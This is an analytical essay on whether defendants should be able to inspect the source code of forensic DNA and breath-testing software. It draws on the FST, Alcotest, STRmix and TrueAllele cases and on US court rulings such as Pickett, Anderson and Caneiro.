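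*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) describes FST's discarding of loci as a workaround. The frequencies of the different alleles at a locus cannot add up to more than 100%, but FST's totals sometimes did, for instance because of stray alleles or because the program gave rare alleles a minimum frequency. The programmers therefore had FST discard any locus whose total came close to 100%.

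Deleting a locus has the same effect as giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. That makes little difference for most people, because a sample that shows nearly all the common alleles fits almost everyone. But if the alleles in the sample have a combined frequency of 97%, about 6% of people (1 − 0.97²) carry at least one allele that the sample lacks. For those people, the locus is evidence that they did not contribute to the sample. If the locus would have given a ratio of 0.2, deleting it makes the total ratio five times as large.

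The deletion can also hurt a suspect whose alleles are all in the sample. Suppose three people left six different alleles at a locus, with none missing and none added. If all three were strangers, the probability of the result is 720 times the product of the six allele frequencies, because six alleles can fall into six places in 720 orders. If the suspect supplied two of the alleles, two strangers must have supplied the other four, which can fall into place in 24 orders. Writing a and b for the frequencies of the suspect's two alleles, the likelihood ratio is

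24 / (720 × a × b) = 1 / (30ab).

If each of the suspect's alleles has a frequency of 5%, the ratio at the locus is about 13, so dropping the locus removes evidence against the suspect. If each has a frequency of 25%, the ratio is 0.53, so dropping the locus removes evidence in the suspect's favour and raises the total ratio by almost 90%.

### Running FST with and without the function

Reading the code showed that the function could do this, but not how often it did. Matthews and colleagues, who included Adams and two New York public defence lawyers, therefore ran the published program on the laboratory's 439 validation mixtures, once with the function on and once with it off. The laboratory had never published the data from these mixtures, and had handed it over on paper in 2012 only after litigation in another case.

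The function dropped at least one locus in 104 of the 439 mixtures (23.7%). The researchers compared all the mixtures with their known contributors. They also compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to it.

They plotted four ratios for each comparison, one per reference population, and concluded that the function tended to move results in the wrong direction, lowering ratios for real contributors and raising them for non-contributors. The laboratory, however, reported only the lowest of the four ratios, with a verbal label. A ratio up to 10 was "limited" support, up to 100 "moderate", up to 1,000 "strong" and anything higher "very strong", with matching labels for ratios below 1. The results for those labels are more mixed.

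| Effect of turning the function on | Contributors | Non-contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Label moved towards exclusion | 24 | 73 |
| Label moved towards inclusion | 12 | 43 |
| Wrong side of 1, function off | 255 | 23 |
| Wrong side of 1, function on | 257 | 23 |

For non-contributors, the function raised five ratios above 1 and lowered about as many below it, so the number of false inclusions stayed at 23. Matthews and colleagues note that this is a rate of 0.08%, compared with 0.03% in the laboratory's full validation study. But the rate was also 0.08% with the function off, so the difference is probably because the 40 mixtures were harder than average. About 99% of the non-contributors had the strongest exclusion label with the function on or off, so most of the upward movement in the plot would not have changed what a jury heard.

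People whose ratios rose from below 1 to above it would still have become suspects because of a deletion that neither they nor their lawyers could have known about. But the change made FST overestimate the likelihood of guilt for some people and underestimate it for others. The numbers therefore do not support the statement in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey Appellate Division decision about access to TrueAllele's code, that FST "was overestimating the likelihood of guilt" as a result of the change. Matthews and colleagues found no sign that anyone had meant to disadvantage the defence.

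Other researchers reached a similar view in 2020 after building a near copy of FST's model and applying it to three-person mixtures. On average, dropping a locus with six alleles favoured the defendant, and dropping one with five favoured the prosecution. Suspects with rare alleles usually benefited, while suspects with common alleles often did not, as expected from the formula above. *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) describes the same 97% rule that Adams found. Buckleton co-developed STRmix, a competing program, so defence experts are not the only ones who say the function exists, though how much harm it did is still disputed.

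The defence could probably have found the function without the code if it had been able to run the program. An expert could have changed a suspect's alleles at one locus after another and noticed that at some loci the ratio never changed. But someone would have had to think of that test, and the laboratory did not let outsiders run FST. A notice that the program had changed might have been enough to prompt the test. After Adams found the function, researchers could also use the code to switch off only that function, which isolates its effect much better than comparing FST with a different program.

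The original validation study could not show the effects of the change, because it described the earlier version of the program. Upturn, a group that works on justice and technology, raised a similar problem with TrueAllele in *Pickett*, telling the court that the version used in that case was newer than every validation study the state had cited. In the same case, Heimdahl and Matthews argued that correct results on tested samples do not guarantee correct results on slightly different ones. FST's rule illustrates this, because it counts a locus at 96.9% in full but excludes one at 97%.

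The New Jersey Appellate Division also wrote that the review had shown FST to be unreliable and that the program "had to be eliminated". The record does not fully support that account. The laboratory replaced FST with a newer program at the start of 2017, after Adams's review but before the code became public, and that October its lawyer was still telling Judge Caproni that the laboratory stood behind the science. Adams had seriously questioned whether the software behaved correctly, and the laboratory called the criticisms cosmetic.

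### The Alcotest breath tester

The Alcotest, made by Draeger, measures alcohol in a driver's breath with two sensors: one measures how the breath absorbs infrared light, and the other is a fuel cell that reacts with alcohol. A driver normally blows twice, which gives four readings, and the device reports the lowest, truncated to two decimal places. If the results from the two breaths differ too much, the driver blows a third time.

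Twenty drivers in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing device made by Draeger. Draeger at first refused to supply the source code, so a retired judge heard four months of evidence without it, including tests on samples of known alcohol concentration, and found the device reliable. Draeger then joined the case. The New Jersey Supreme Court's order in *State v. Chun* (2007) allowed the defendants to have the code analysed at their own expense, and two independent firms examined it. Justice Hoens (2008), in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, describes the four main issues that emerged.

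| Feature of the code | How it came to light | Could it cause a wrong report, in the court's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Draeger's own expert identified it | Yes, after a third breath |
| Correction for an ageing fuel cell | Draeger's programmer revealed it | No |
| Extra weight on later readings | Analysis of the code | No |
| Disabled detector for catastrophic errors | Analysis of the code | No |

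The buffer overflow was a real mistake. Three breaths produce six readings, but the programmer had set aside room for only four, and the overflow corrupted the second fuel-cell reading. When that was the lowest valid reading, the device reported the next lowest instead.

In a hypothetical test, the infrared and fuel-cell readings are 0.092 and 0.091 for the first breath, 0.081 and 0.079 for the second, and 0.082 and 0.081 for the third. The second and third breaths agree, so the device should report 0.07. When the 0.079 reading is lost, it reports 0.08, which is the legal limit for most drivers.

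The court estimated that about 5% of drivers would ordinarily need a third breath. Fewer had been giving one because the state had doubled the difference it allowed between the first two, which partly hid the error. Because the printed report listed all six readings correctly, the court could order the state to recalculate every affected result with a worksheet instead of throwing the tests out. Tests on known samples would easily miss a fault like this, since a steady source of alcohol vapour rarely produces two readings far enough apart to trigger a third.

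The fuel-cell correction is a more interesting test of inspection because both independent firms read the code and neither noticed it. Brian Shaffer, the programmer responsible for the code, mentioned it near the end of his testimony. An ageing fuel cell reacts more slowly, so the device stops measuring before the reaction ends and reads too low. When the device detects this, it raises the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between the two sensors.

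The correction could decide a case. If the infrared reading is 0.086 and the fuel cell reading is 0.078, the correction can add 0.002 to the fuel cell reading, and a reported 0.07 becomes 0.08. The defendants also fairly complained that Draeger had advertised two independent measurements when one could influence the other. Hoens agreed that this undercut the company's marketing but found the correction scientifically sound, since it restores only part of what an old cell fails to measure. Still, the court ordered the state to recalibrate the devices every six months instead of once a year.

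The other two issues mattered less. The device averages its first two infrared readings, then averages that result with the third reading, and so on, so the last reading always counts for half of the final average. The court accepted this because the end of a breath contains the deepest lung air. The experts mostly agreed that, with the error detector disabled, a catastrophic error would make the machine freeze rather than print a wrong number. The court ordered the state to have the detector switched back on.

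A defence expert also claimed to have found thousands of programming errors. The court attributed these to programming style because there was no evidence that any of them affected a result. It then said it was "confident that its errors have been revealed", which seems too strong when two teams of reviewers had just missed a routine that changes readings. The court's better argument, elsewhere in the opinion, was that the Alcotest had measured known samples accurately and that its fuel-cell reading was sometimes higher than its infrared reading, which would not happen if hidden code were always raising the fuel-cell reading to match the infrared one. The court was relying on tests to limit how bad an undiscovered fault could be.

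In *Pickett*, the Appellate Division summarised these findings by saying that "outside objective analysis" had revealed significant errors in the Alcotest's code. But the manufacturer's expert found the only error that could produce a wrong report, and the manufacturer's programmer explained it. They might never have looked without the court's order, so the defendants can still take some credit for the discovery.

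### How STRmix's faults came to light

STRmix's developers acknowledged coding faults in 2015, after the program had been in use for several years. The *Pickett* opinion gives two incompatible accounts of who found them.

Early in its opinion, the court says that analysts discovered the errors after STRmix "was forced to reveal its source code". It later says that independent analysts reviewed the code and found false results in sixty cases. But near the end, the court concedes that testing had detected the errors before anyone found them by reading the code. It cites *A "Source" of Error* (Taylor, Bright and Buckleton, 2017), a commentary by three of STRmix's developers.

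The developers have an obvious interest in saying that they caught their own mistakes, but their account is the more believable one because the court accepted it even though it weakened the court's case for disclosure. The court's figure of 60 false results also needs care. Heimdahl and Matthews told the court that one fault had affected 60 criminal cases, 24 of which needed new likelihood ratios. The court also cited an Australian newspaper report that the likelihood ratios in the new and original statements appeared to be the same.

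Outsiders have since read STRmix's code, with disputed results. Gill and colleagues, in a review co-written by two of the program's developers, report that one independent analyst inspected it three times under a confidentiality agreement. The analyst criticised the coding practice and documentation, and warned that some habits raised the risk of undiscovered faults, but identified no fault that affected the output. Adams, who inspected the code in 2015, told the court in *Pickett* of "potential issues" that harmed how the program worked and "could not have been learned from any other source". The court did not specify these issues in its opinion.

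More faults have come out over time. In a second declaration in *Ellis*, *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews*, Adams and Matthews (2021) counted fourteen that the developers had disclosed by January of that year, all affecting likelihood ratios in versions used for casework. They added that developers sometimes disclose a fault years after finding it and do not always recalculate the affected cases. This is a good reason to want developers to disclose known faults, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders need to read the code, unless outsiders found the faults.

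### TrueAllele and the *Ellis* inspection

Adams and Matthews gave reasons to expect faults in TrueAllele too. It is complicated scientific software with few users, and nobody can check its answers by hand. Adams had also seen a 46-page list of changes to the part of the program that calculates and displays likelihood ratios. The list used the word "bug" 101 times, although Adams acknowledged that not all of the bugs seemed to have much effect.

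*Ellis* ended in a guilty plea, so no appeal court reviewed the protective order and no trial tested what the defence experts had seen in the code. One of those experts later testified for Hunter Anderson. According to Judge Bove, this expert wanted more access than the *Ellis* court had allowed, but identified no specific problem in TrueAllele from inspecting the code in that case.

Anderson's lawyers fell back on an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, which would mean roughly 1,000 errors. This estimate was part of what Judge Bove dismissed as speculation, since an average from other software does not show that TrueAllele has any errors.

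Because the findings are under seal, outsiders cannot tell whether the experts found anything serious. They may have found nothing serious, and that possibility should count for something in TrueAllele's favour. They may also have lacked the access they needed, or found something that the protective order kept them from disclosing. The last possibility is less likely than it sounds, since Anderson's lawyers could have asked the *Ellis* court for permission to use the material and did not.

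### Time, tools and a million-dollar penalty

Reading a large program takes a long time, but estimates of how long differ. Perlin, TrueAllele's inventor, told the court in *Pickett* that a person could read about ten lines an hour. At that rate, TrueAllele's 170,000 lines would take 17,000 hours, or eight and a half years of full-time work. Adams and Matthews cite a rate of about 200 lines an hour, at which the same code would take 850 hours, or about five months.

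Neither figure describes how an expert would normally work. Adams and Matthews explain that reviewers use software tools to search the code, follow links between its parts and flag common mistakes. Reviewers also run the program one step at a time and watch the numbers change. For this they need a computer with the code on it, permission to install tools, and everything required to build a working program from the code.

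The terms Cybergenetics first offered Corey Pickett's defence ruled out nearly all of this. An expert could look at the code only at a time and place the company chose, while a company representative watched and a camera recorded. The expert could not connect storage devices to the computer or bring a phone or tablet, and could take notes only by hand and had to give them to the company afterwards. Any breach carried an automatic $1,000,000 penalty.

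Cybergenetics later dropped some conditions, including the requirement to hand over notes, but kept the rule on handwriting. The state still wanted the million-dollar penalty, and also wanted the defence to carry $3,000,000 in liability insurance. Adams told the court that the terms would prevent a rigorous inspection and doubted that any expert would accept that much liability. The defence proposed other terms, which provided for screenshots of relevant lines and sealed court filings, and barred anyone with a stake in a competing product.

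The company had a secret to protect, and Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software. But he also estimated that reviewing the code would take eight and a half years, which made the company's offer of a few supervised visits with handwritten notes hard to defend. The New Jersey Appellate Division noticed this when it ordered access on better terms. Under the company's terms, an expert would have little chance of finding a subtle fault in code that hard to follow, so failing to find one would be almost no evidence that the program had none.

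These cases cannot establish how often a proper inspection finds a serious fault. Courts granted access where defendants fought hardest for it, sometimes because there was already reason for suspicion, so the inspected programs are not a random sample. The reviewers had different amounts of time and access, and "serious" could mean anything from an undisclosed deletion with mixed effects to a wrong number on a police report. Protective orders may conceal some findings, and nobody can count the faults that every reviewer missed.

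Even without these problems, four programs would be too few to estimate how often inspection succeeds. If FST and the Alcotest count as successes and STRmix and TrueAllele as failures, and the four are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 93%.

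## How courts ruled on access to source code

Judges had to rule before there was better evidence about how often inspection finds faults. They had to decide whether the program's output was reliable enough for a jury to hear, and whether the defence could inspect the code. The second question is a matter of discovery, the rules on what each side must hand over before trial. A judge can admit a likelihood ratio and still let the defence inspect the code to challenge it, or exclude the ratio without anyone having read the code. In practice, though, courts have often let their ruling on reliability decide whether the defence got access.

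### Decisions that found testing sufficient

A Pennsylvania appeal court was the first to rule on whether TrueAllele was admissible, in *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012). It reasoned that scientists can validate a computerised process even if the code is not public, and that releasing the code would hurt the company commercially. It also cited two peer-reviewed studies but, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division, never mentioned that Perlin, TrueAllele's inventor, had written or co-written both. The court's reasoning about public access is a poor answer to later defendants, who mostly wanted to inspect the code confidentially under a protective order.

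Other courts followed, including a California appeal court in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), which the Appellate Division lists among the decisions that relied heavily on *Foley*. Nebraska's highest court found TrueAllele reliable in *State v. Simmer* (2019) without requiring disclosure of its source code, and New York's did the same in *People v. Wakefield* (2022) under the *Frye* test. A lower New York court had already considered in *Wakefield* whether a defendant has a constitutional right to confront a program as an accuser. It held that TrueAllele's output counted as testimony but that the witness was Perlin, whom the defence could cross-examine.

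In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge's decision to exclude a STRmix result on DNA from the grip of a gun. Judge Lemieux (2025) summarises the reasoning in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a later ruling on STRmix. Laboratories can test the program on mixtures whose contributors they know. It was right more than 99% of the time, and its false positives tended to come with low likelihood ratios. The Sixth Circuit required a method's reliability to be testable but did not expect the method to be right every time. It also warned that a high ratio could show that Gissantaner's DNA was on the gun but not how it got there.

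### *Anderson*

Judge Bove agreed with nearly all of *Gissantaner* and extended it to TrueAllele. The government did not have to show that TrueAllele's answer was right, because the standard for admitting expert testimony is lower than the standard for proving it correct.

Most of the dispute over source code concerned testability, the first *Daubert* factor. In Bove's view, the method passes if someone could run objective tests that might prove it wrong, even if no one has. Anderson's lawyers could have run such tests. They had the published algorithm and a computer running TrueAllele, and the government gave them the DNA profiles from the gun and from their client, records of how the company had tested the program's two main parts, the change log, and the results from the five other programs.

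The defence wanted to check whether the code correctly implements TrueAllele's algorithm. Bove's description of the code as "just a compilation of words and programmer syntax implementing TrueAllele's algorithm" assumes that it does, and so implies that a defendant who has the algorithm and the running program is missing little. But code can differ from the published method. New York's FST, for example, had a function that its published method did not mention. Bove accepted that code can contain faults and suggested that the defence could have compared the change log with the openly available code of the other programs. This would probably have revealed little, because other people wrote those programs, some of them for quite different models, and their code would likely differ from TrueAllele's even if TrueAllele's were perfect.

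The better argument is practical. A coding fault matters to a defendant only if it changes the output, and the defence had been offered every chance to look for strange outputs. It also had an expert who had seen the code in *Ellis* and still could not name a fault. Bove refused to "authorize a fishing expedition" on that record.

Bove took the fairness complaint seriously but thought the defence had brought it under the wrong rule, since "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device." Federal law already requires prosecutors to disclose material about their experts and any evidence that favours the defence, and a judge can throw out the testimony of an expert who stonewalls under cross-examination. But the general discovery rule, as Bove describes it, covers information held by the prosecution team, and a private company holds TrueAllele's code. He does not say whether any of the rules he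 lists would cover the code. A subpoena is probably more promising, since the defence in *Johnson* used one to get FST's code.

The defence also argued that TrueAllele was not generally accepted among computer scientists and software engineers. Bove replied that they were the wrong people to ask. Earlier decisions in the same circuit had looked to the field of "forensic identification" for fingerprints and to forensic geneticists for DNA statistics. He also worried that the argument had no clear limit, because nearly every science now uses software. That worry is reasonable, but some evidence depends on software more than other evidence does. A chemist who averages five readings in a spreadsheet could do it by hand, but nobody could produce TrueAllele's figure of 11.5 trillion without the program.

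Acceptance among forensic scientists was easy to show. Perlin testified that about 400 organisations had used TrueAllele over more than 25 years, that more than 250 criminal defence teams had also used it, and that courts had ruled it admissible in 37 American cases.

### *Chun* and *Pickett*

In *State v. Chun*, New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered disclosure of the Alcotest breath tester's source code before deciding whether the device was reliable. When the court admitted the results in 2008, it imposed conditions based on the code inspection, such as recalculating the third-breath tests and recalibrating the devices more often. Tests on known samples alone would have given the court no reason to impose most of these conditions.

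*State v. Pickett* applied the same approach to DNA software. In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police found a revolver and a ski mask along the suspects' route. Conventional analysis identified Corey Pickett as the main source of DNA on the mask, and TrueAllele linked him to the revolver. Perlin testified for two days at a *Frye* hearing. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for TrueAllele's source code, and the trial judge refused.

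The Appellate Division reversed in February 2021. It held that when the prosecution relies on novel probabilistic genotyping software, a defendant who shows a "particularized need" may have the source code and the development records under a protective order. A judge deciding whether the defendant has shown that need should consider:

- whether there is a rational basis for ordering a party to try to produce the material, including how far expert testimony supports the request;
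- how specific the request is;
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, for example with a protective order;
- any other relevant factors unique to the case.

The test can limit access. In *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), the same court had set aside an order to produce the algorithms behind a ballistics imaging device because the record did not yet show why the defence needed them. *State v. Miles*, a 2026 New Jersey decision on facial recognition, similarly held that the defence was entitled to disclosure about the use of the technology but that its request for source code was premature.

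Pickett's lawyers had done more groundwork. Their expert, Nathaniel Adams, filed a 24-page declaration explaining what he would check and why he needed to run the code as well as read it. The lawyers asked for the version used in the case, the outside code libraries it depended on, and records of crashes and bugs. To address secrecy concerns, they produced an Illinois order that had protected STRmix's code without an automatic fine. The Appellate Division noted that the model order for patent cases in northern California, where the commercial stakes are very high, also has no such fine and allows experts to print parts of the code.

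The State answered that 36 validation studies had shown TrueAllele to be reliable. The Appellate Division objected that none of the studies examined whether the code correctly carried out the method, which a council of presidential science advisers had listed in 2016 as a separate question from whether the method was valid. The court also noted that the company or crime laboratories had run all the studies, that Perlin had written six of the seven published in peer-reviewed journals, and that FST had passed validation studies too. Finally, unlike a breath tester's result, which can be checked against a blood sample, a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against, so the judges thought that examining how the code was written was "the closest substitute."

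That last objection is the strongest, although reading the code can show that the program follows its method but not that the method is right. The FST example is weaker because the laboratory changed the program after the validation study.

The Appellate Division also said that if a defendant used TrueAllele to prove innocence, the prosecution would have an equally strong claim to the source code.

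### Comparing the two decisions

| | *Pickett* (2021) | *Anderson* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | May the defence see the code before the judge rules on reliability? | Is the result admissible without the defence seeing the code? |
| Legal test | *Frye*, with New Jersey's broad discovery rules | *Daubert* and Rule 702 |
| Review on appeal | The judges examined the evidence afresh | The judges asked whether the trial judge had abused their discretion |
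| How to check the software | Read the code and run it | Run the program on known samples |
| Relevant experts | DNA scientists and computer scientists | Forensic DNA scientists |
| Studies by the developer | A serious weakness | A subject for cross-examination |
| Risk of undiscovered faults | A reason to inspect | Speculation unless tied to TrueAllele |
| Earlier rulings for TrueAllele | A "house of cards" | Support for general acceptance |

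The first three rows explain much of the difference between the decisions, and both could be legally correct. A federal defendant who lost with Anderson's argument could still get the code by subpoena. Winning with Pickett's argument in New Jersey would let a defendant inspect the code, but the judge could still admit the evidence.

The courts in the remaining rows disagree, mainly about which side should bear the burden when the code's reliability is unknown. In *Pickett*, the prosecution had to give access to the code because nobody outside the company had checked it. In *Anderson*, the defence had to give a specific reason to think something was wrong. A defendant who has never seen the code will struggle to do that, so the *Anderson* rule risks being circular. The rule was less unfair to Anderson than it would be to most defendants, because his expert had seen TrueAllele's code in another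 case.

Which court was right about testing depends on the kind of fault. If a fault often makes strangers look like contributors, testing will find it faster than reading 170,000 lines of code. Testing is much worse at finding faults that appear only in rare samples or that make a likelihood ratio a thousand times too large without moving it from one side of 1 to the other. *Pickett* seems clearly better on which experts count, because geneticists can judge whether the model makes sense but have no special ability to tell whether the code matches it.

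### Access in practice: *Caneiro*

In a later New Jersey case, the defence gained access to STRmix's source code. Prosecutors had charged Paul Caneiro with murdering four people at a house in Colts Neck in 2018, and two laboratories had used two different versions of STRmix on the evidence. While the case was pending, the state's Supreme Court replaced *Frye* with a test much like *Daubert* for expert evidence in criminal cases. Judge Lemieux admitted the STRmix results in March 2025 after twelve days of testimony and argument.

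The parties had agreed on a protective order in August 2022. Caneiro's lawyer expected the code review to take one day, and Adams, again the defence's expert, got three days that November. He had expected to run the program while watching the code, but he could not build a working copy. The developer's side sent some missing documents on the first afternoon, but he then found he also needed a licence file. Adams maintained that he had asked the developer's lawyers for help, but Lemieux found that he had not, and that the company learned of the problem only from Adams's report, dated July 2023.

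A second defence expert, Paul Martin, also ran into trouble, but he asked for help and got it. The defence had hired him only to judge the code's general quality. He read the code without running it, looked closely at a few parts, and told the court he was not "bug hunting." He thought the code was "quite good." The defence conceded that neither expert had found a bug.

Lemieux treated this inspection as a kind of peer review, because programmers rarely publish their code in journals. He agreed with *Pickett* that both DNA science and computer science were relevant. But he rejected the defence's claim that STRmix needed the independent verification and validation expected of safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls. A jury hears an expert explain a wrong STRmix number and a lawyer challenge it before the number can do harm, whereas a brake failure crashes a car at once.

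That is a fair distinction for defendants who go to trial. It offers less to someone who pleads guilty after seeing the number.

Lemieux recognised that surviving a code review "only shows that no affirmative proof of unreliability was found," but his conclusion still lists "multiple opportunities for code review" among the reasons for trusting the program. Those reviews should have counted for very little, because one lasted three days without a working copy and the other was a skim by someone who was not looking for faults. The defence was partly to blame for how little it got done, but the judge still learned no more about the code than if inspection had been forbidden.

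In *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, the defence brief for Caneiro, Lerer (2025) argued more generally that tests on known samples test the science behind STRmix but leave most of the code unexamined. If the program reported a likelihood ratio of 10,000 for a true contributor when it should have reported 50,000, a validation study would normally record a success, because both numbers are above 1. Lerer also argued that a single analysis involves far too many calculations for anyone to check by hand.

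Lemieux had a good answer to that last point. STRmix writes out the steps of its calculations, and a criminologist at the California Department of Justice had found three coding errors by working through them. If a program records its intermediate steps, outsiders can catch some implementation errors without seeing the code, though the work is slow and somebody has to be willing to do it. The answer deals less well with Lerer's example of 10,000 and 50,000, since few people will recalculate a result that looks plausible.

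Lerer also argued that everyone involved with an autopilot wants the plane to fly safely, whereas the incentives around DNA software are different. Police and prosecutors are the customers, but defendants suffer from the mistakes, so the customers have less reason to look for flaws. Lemieux thought this concern was overdone, because the analysts who test STRmix are salaried scientists with no personal stake in the program. Their pay may not depend on it, but a laboratory that has used a program in hundreds of cases would find it awkward to discover a serious fault.

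*Caneiro* also weakened part of the factual basis for *Pickett*. Heimdahl, who had co-signed a brief in *Pickett* about faults in other forensic programs, testified for Caneiro. Cross-examination revealed that his claims about recalculated STRmix results and faulty breath testers came from newspaper reports, and Lemieux found both accounts inaccurate. The Appellate Division had relied heavily on what outsiders supposedly found in STRmix, although the argument that unread code may contain faults does not depend on those examples.

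### Exclusions that did not depend on the code

Judges sometimes exclude results from these programs. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), a federal judge in southern California excluded a STRmix result for DNA from a handgun. Ortiz accepted that STRmix was reliable in general, but objected that it could be used only on mixtures of up to five people and that this one probably contained DNA from six. The analyst's best estimate was five, but the analyst could not rule out a sixth. Lemieux thought *Ortiz* was sound but distinguished it because nobody had suggested that the mixtures in *Caneiro* contained DNA from that many people.

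*United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* (2025), a brief by Hausman, Pollock and colleagues for defence organisations supporting Johnston, concerns DNA from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. The federal trial judge in New York found the evidence unreliable because of gaps in what that particular laboratory could do, and because the government had not given the laboratory facts it needed about the case. She also found it irrelevant, since nobody disputed that the relatives had left DNA on their own comforter. The government appealed. Even perfect source code would not have removed the risk, raised in the brief, that jurors might take the DNA as proof of an assault when ordinary use of the comforter explained it equally well.

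In *United States v. Russell* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the trial judge had erred by not holding a *Daubert* hearing on STRmix, and that the error was not harmless. It relied largely on the draft of NIST's review. The decision sets no precedent, and Judge Bove gave it little weight because Anderson had received a *Daubert* hearing.

In *People v. Hillary*, the New York murder case, the laboratory had not validated STRmix for its own use. As in *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, the defence won by asking whether the laboratory had shown that it could handle the kind of sample in the case. Answering that question doesn't require disclosing trade secrets, and a judge can understand the answer without learning to program. Three cases are not many, and they don't make code inspection pointless, but a defence lawyer with limited time would probably do well to start with the validation records.

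### Who can make use of access

Public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, normally have limited time to challenge forensic software. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in American public defence about challenging such software, including DNA programs and facial recognition. Some were public defenders, and others were specialists who help them with technology.

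The lawyers depended heavily on experts and on colleagues who already knew the software. These advisers told them which records to request, looked for flaws in the results, and helped explain the flaws to judges and jurors, who often accepted the software's output without question. But defenders had trouble finding experts who were available and willing, and their offices often could not afford to employ their own. Jin and Salehi cite a survey in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload. Until recently, some defenders in New Orleans handled so many minor cases that they had about seven minutes for each client.

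A right to inspect code is of little use to a lawyer who has about seven minutes for each client. Reading TrueAllele's code once would take 850 hours, even at the faster of the speeds experts have quoted, and that lawyer would spend the same time on about 7,300 clients. Lack of money is not the only obstacle. In *Caneiro*, the defence had several experts and two rounds of access but still did not get a thorough review.

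Winning access to software can help a defendant even if the defence never uses it. Several people told Jin and Salehi that prosecutors or software companies had withdrawn evidence once a judge allowed the defence to examine the software properly. But nobody then examines the software, and the next defendant has to seek access again. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common such withdrawals are. A withdrawal also does not prove that there was something to hide, since a company may value secrecy more than one conviction.

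### Why favourable rulings are weak evidence of accuracy

By the time of *Pickett*, eighteen courts had rejected calls for an independent evaluation of TrueAllele's code.

That would be a good argument if the courts had decided independently. Suppose a judge has an even chance of approving a faulty program. Eighteen judges working separately would all approve it only about once in 262,000 times (0.5¹⁸). If the first judge decides and the other seventeen follow, they all approve it half the time. The actual decisions fell somewhere between these two cases, but the Appellate Division thought they were closer to the second. Later courts had repeated *Foley*'s reasoning without examining it further, and they relied largely on Perlin's testimony and on studies he had helped write.

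Lemieux disagreed with part of this. He pointed out that *Pickett* concerned access rather than reliability, and that *Foley* was the only published precedent among the decisions the *Pickett* court criticised. He thought it would be reckless to ignore other judges' conclusions, provided one looked at their reasons. That seems right, but it means the rulings are persuasive because of their reasoning, and their number adds little.

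Courts can also use earlier rulings as evidence for admitting a program. In *Anderson*, TrueAllele's admission in 37 earlier cases helped show that scientists generally accepted it. New Jersey also allows judges to treat earlier decisions as a sign of general acceptance. A few early rulings admitting a program can therefore make it easier to admit in later cases, even if there is no new evidence about how well it works.

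A decision to affirm on appeal is usually a milder endorsement than it appears. The judges in *Anderson* reviewed the decision on TrueAllele for abuse of discretion, meaning they asked whether the trial judge's decision was reasonable. Under that standard, two trial judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same program and both be upheld. Appeal judges do sometimes reverse under *Daubert*, as they did in *Gissantaner*.

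Guilty pleas also prevent challenges at trial. Judge Bove left several of Anderson's complaints to cross-examination, but no trial took place because Anderson had pleaded guilty and kept only the right to appeal. *Ellis* also ended in a plea. Some of Jin and Salehi's interviewees described prosecutors withdrawing evidence when a judge ordered close scrutiny. If prosecutors do this, the cases most likely to lead to an unfavourable ruling may end without one.

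Even a full trial would not show whether the court had been right about the software. A judge who admits a ratio of 11.5 trillion normally never learns who touched the gun, so there is no record of how often judges who trusted these programs were mistaken.

Courts have taken very different views of FST. In *Gissantaner*, the Sixth Circuit cited another federal appeals court's ruling that scientists generally accepted FST, although only one laboratory had ever used it. The Legal Aid Society told the Appellate Division that New York's highest court, in *People v. Williams* (2020), had said lower courts were wrong to rely on repeated rulings and should have looked for support from scientists with no professional interest in FST.

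Some rulings carry independent information. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), the federal court in Minnesota appointed a neutral expert, called a special master, who reviewed the main STRmix validation studies and wrote a 50-page report. The expert concluded that the program seemed to work extremely well when used as it had been in those studies, and that false matches occurred about as often as chance would predict. Lemieux drew on that report at length. Anyone can read the report and disagree with it, which makes it better evidence about STRmix than a long list of courts that admitted the program.

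## What forensic standards and proposed evidence rules demand

One of the *Daubert* factors is whether standards exist for a technique. Forensic DNA software has several. Between 2015 and 2020, four bodies published views on how to check it, and all four called for tests on known samples. None told laboratories to have an outsider read the code before using a program, and only one called for testers with no connection to the developer.

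### Four documents on DNA software

The FBI sponsors a committee of DNA scientists called the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM). Its 2015 guidelines for probabilistic genotyping divide validation into two stages. The first, developmental validation, tests whether the program works at all, and the developer may do it. Each laboratory then does its own internal validation to test whether the program works with its equipment and settings.

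The guidelines also require a laboratory to validate its software again after any change that could affect how the program interprets a sample. Other changes need only a smaller check. This seems the right remedy for what happened with FST, except that the laboratory normally decides which kind of change it has made. New York's laboratory maintained that its change had not affected the methodology, so it could have followed the 2015 guidelines and still run only its twelve-sample check.

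The International Society for Forensic Genetics (ISFG) published recommendations on software validation in 2016. They give developers more responsibilities, such as documenting the statistical model, tracking versions and telling users about changes. The society's DNA commission did not think reading source code was a useful way to establish facts in court, because a rigorous validation study should reveal any errors. It still said developers should make the code available if a court asked for it. John Buckleton, who co-developed STRmix, co-wrote the recommendations.

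The commission was too optimistic about validation studies. A study that counted only false inclusions would have missed FST's hidden function, because the function did not change the number of false inclusions.

Also in 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers, reviewed forensic methods. It thought probabilistic genotyping was a great improvement on human judgement but wanted to know whether the method was scientifically valid and whether the software implemented it correctly. Developers had done most of the studies, and PCAST wanted several independent groups to test the programs on a wide range of DNA mixtures.

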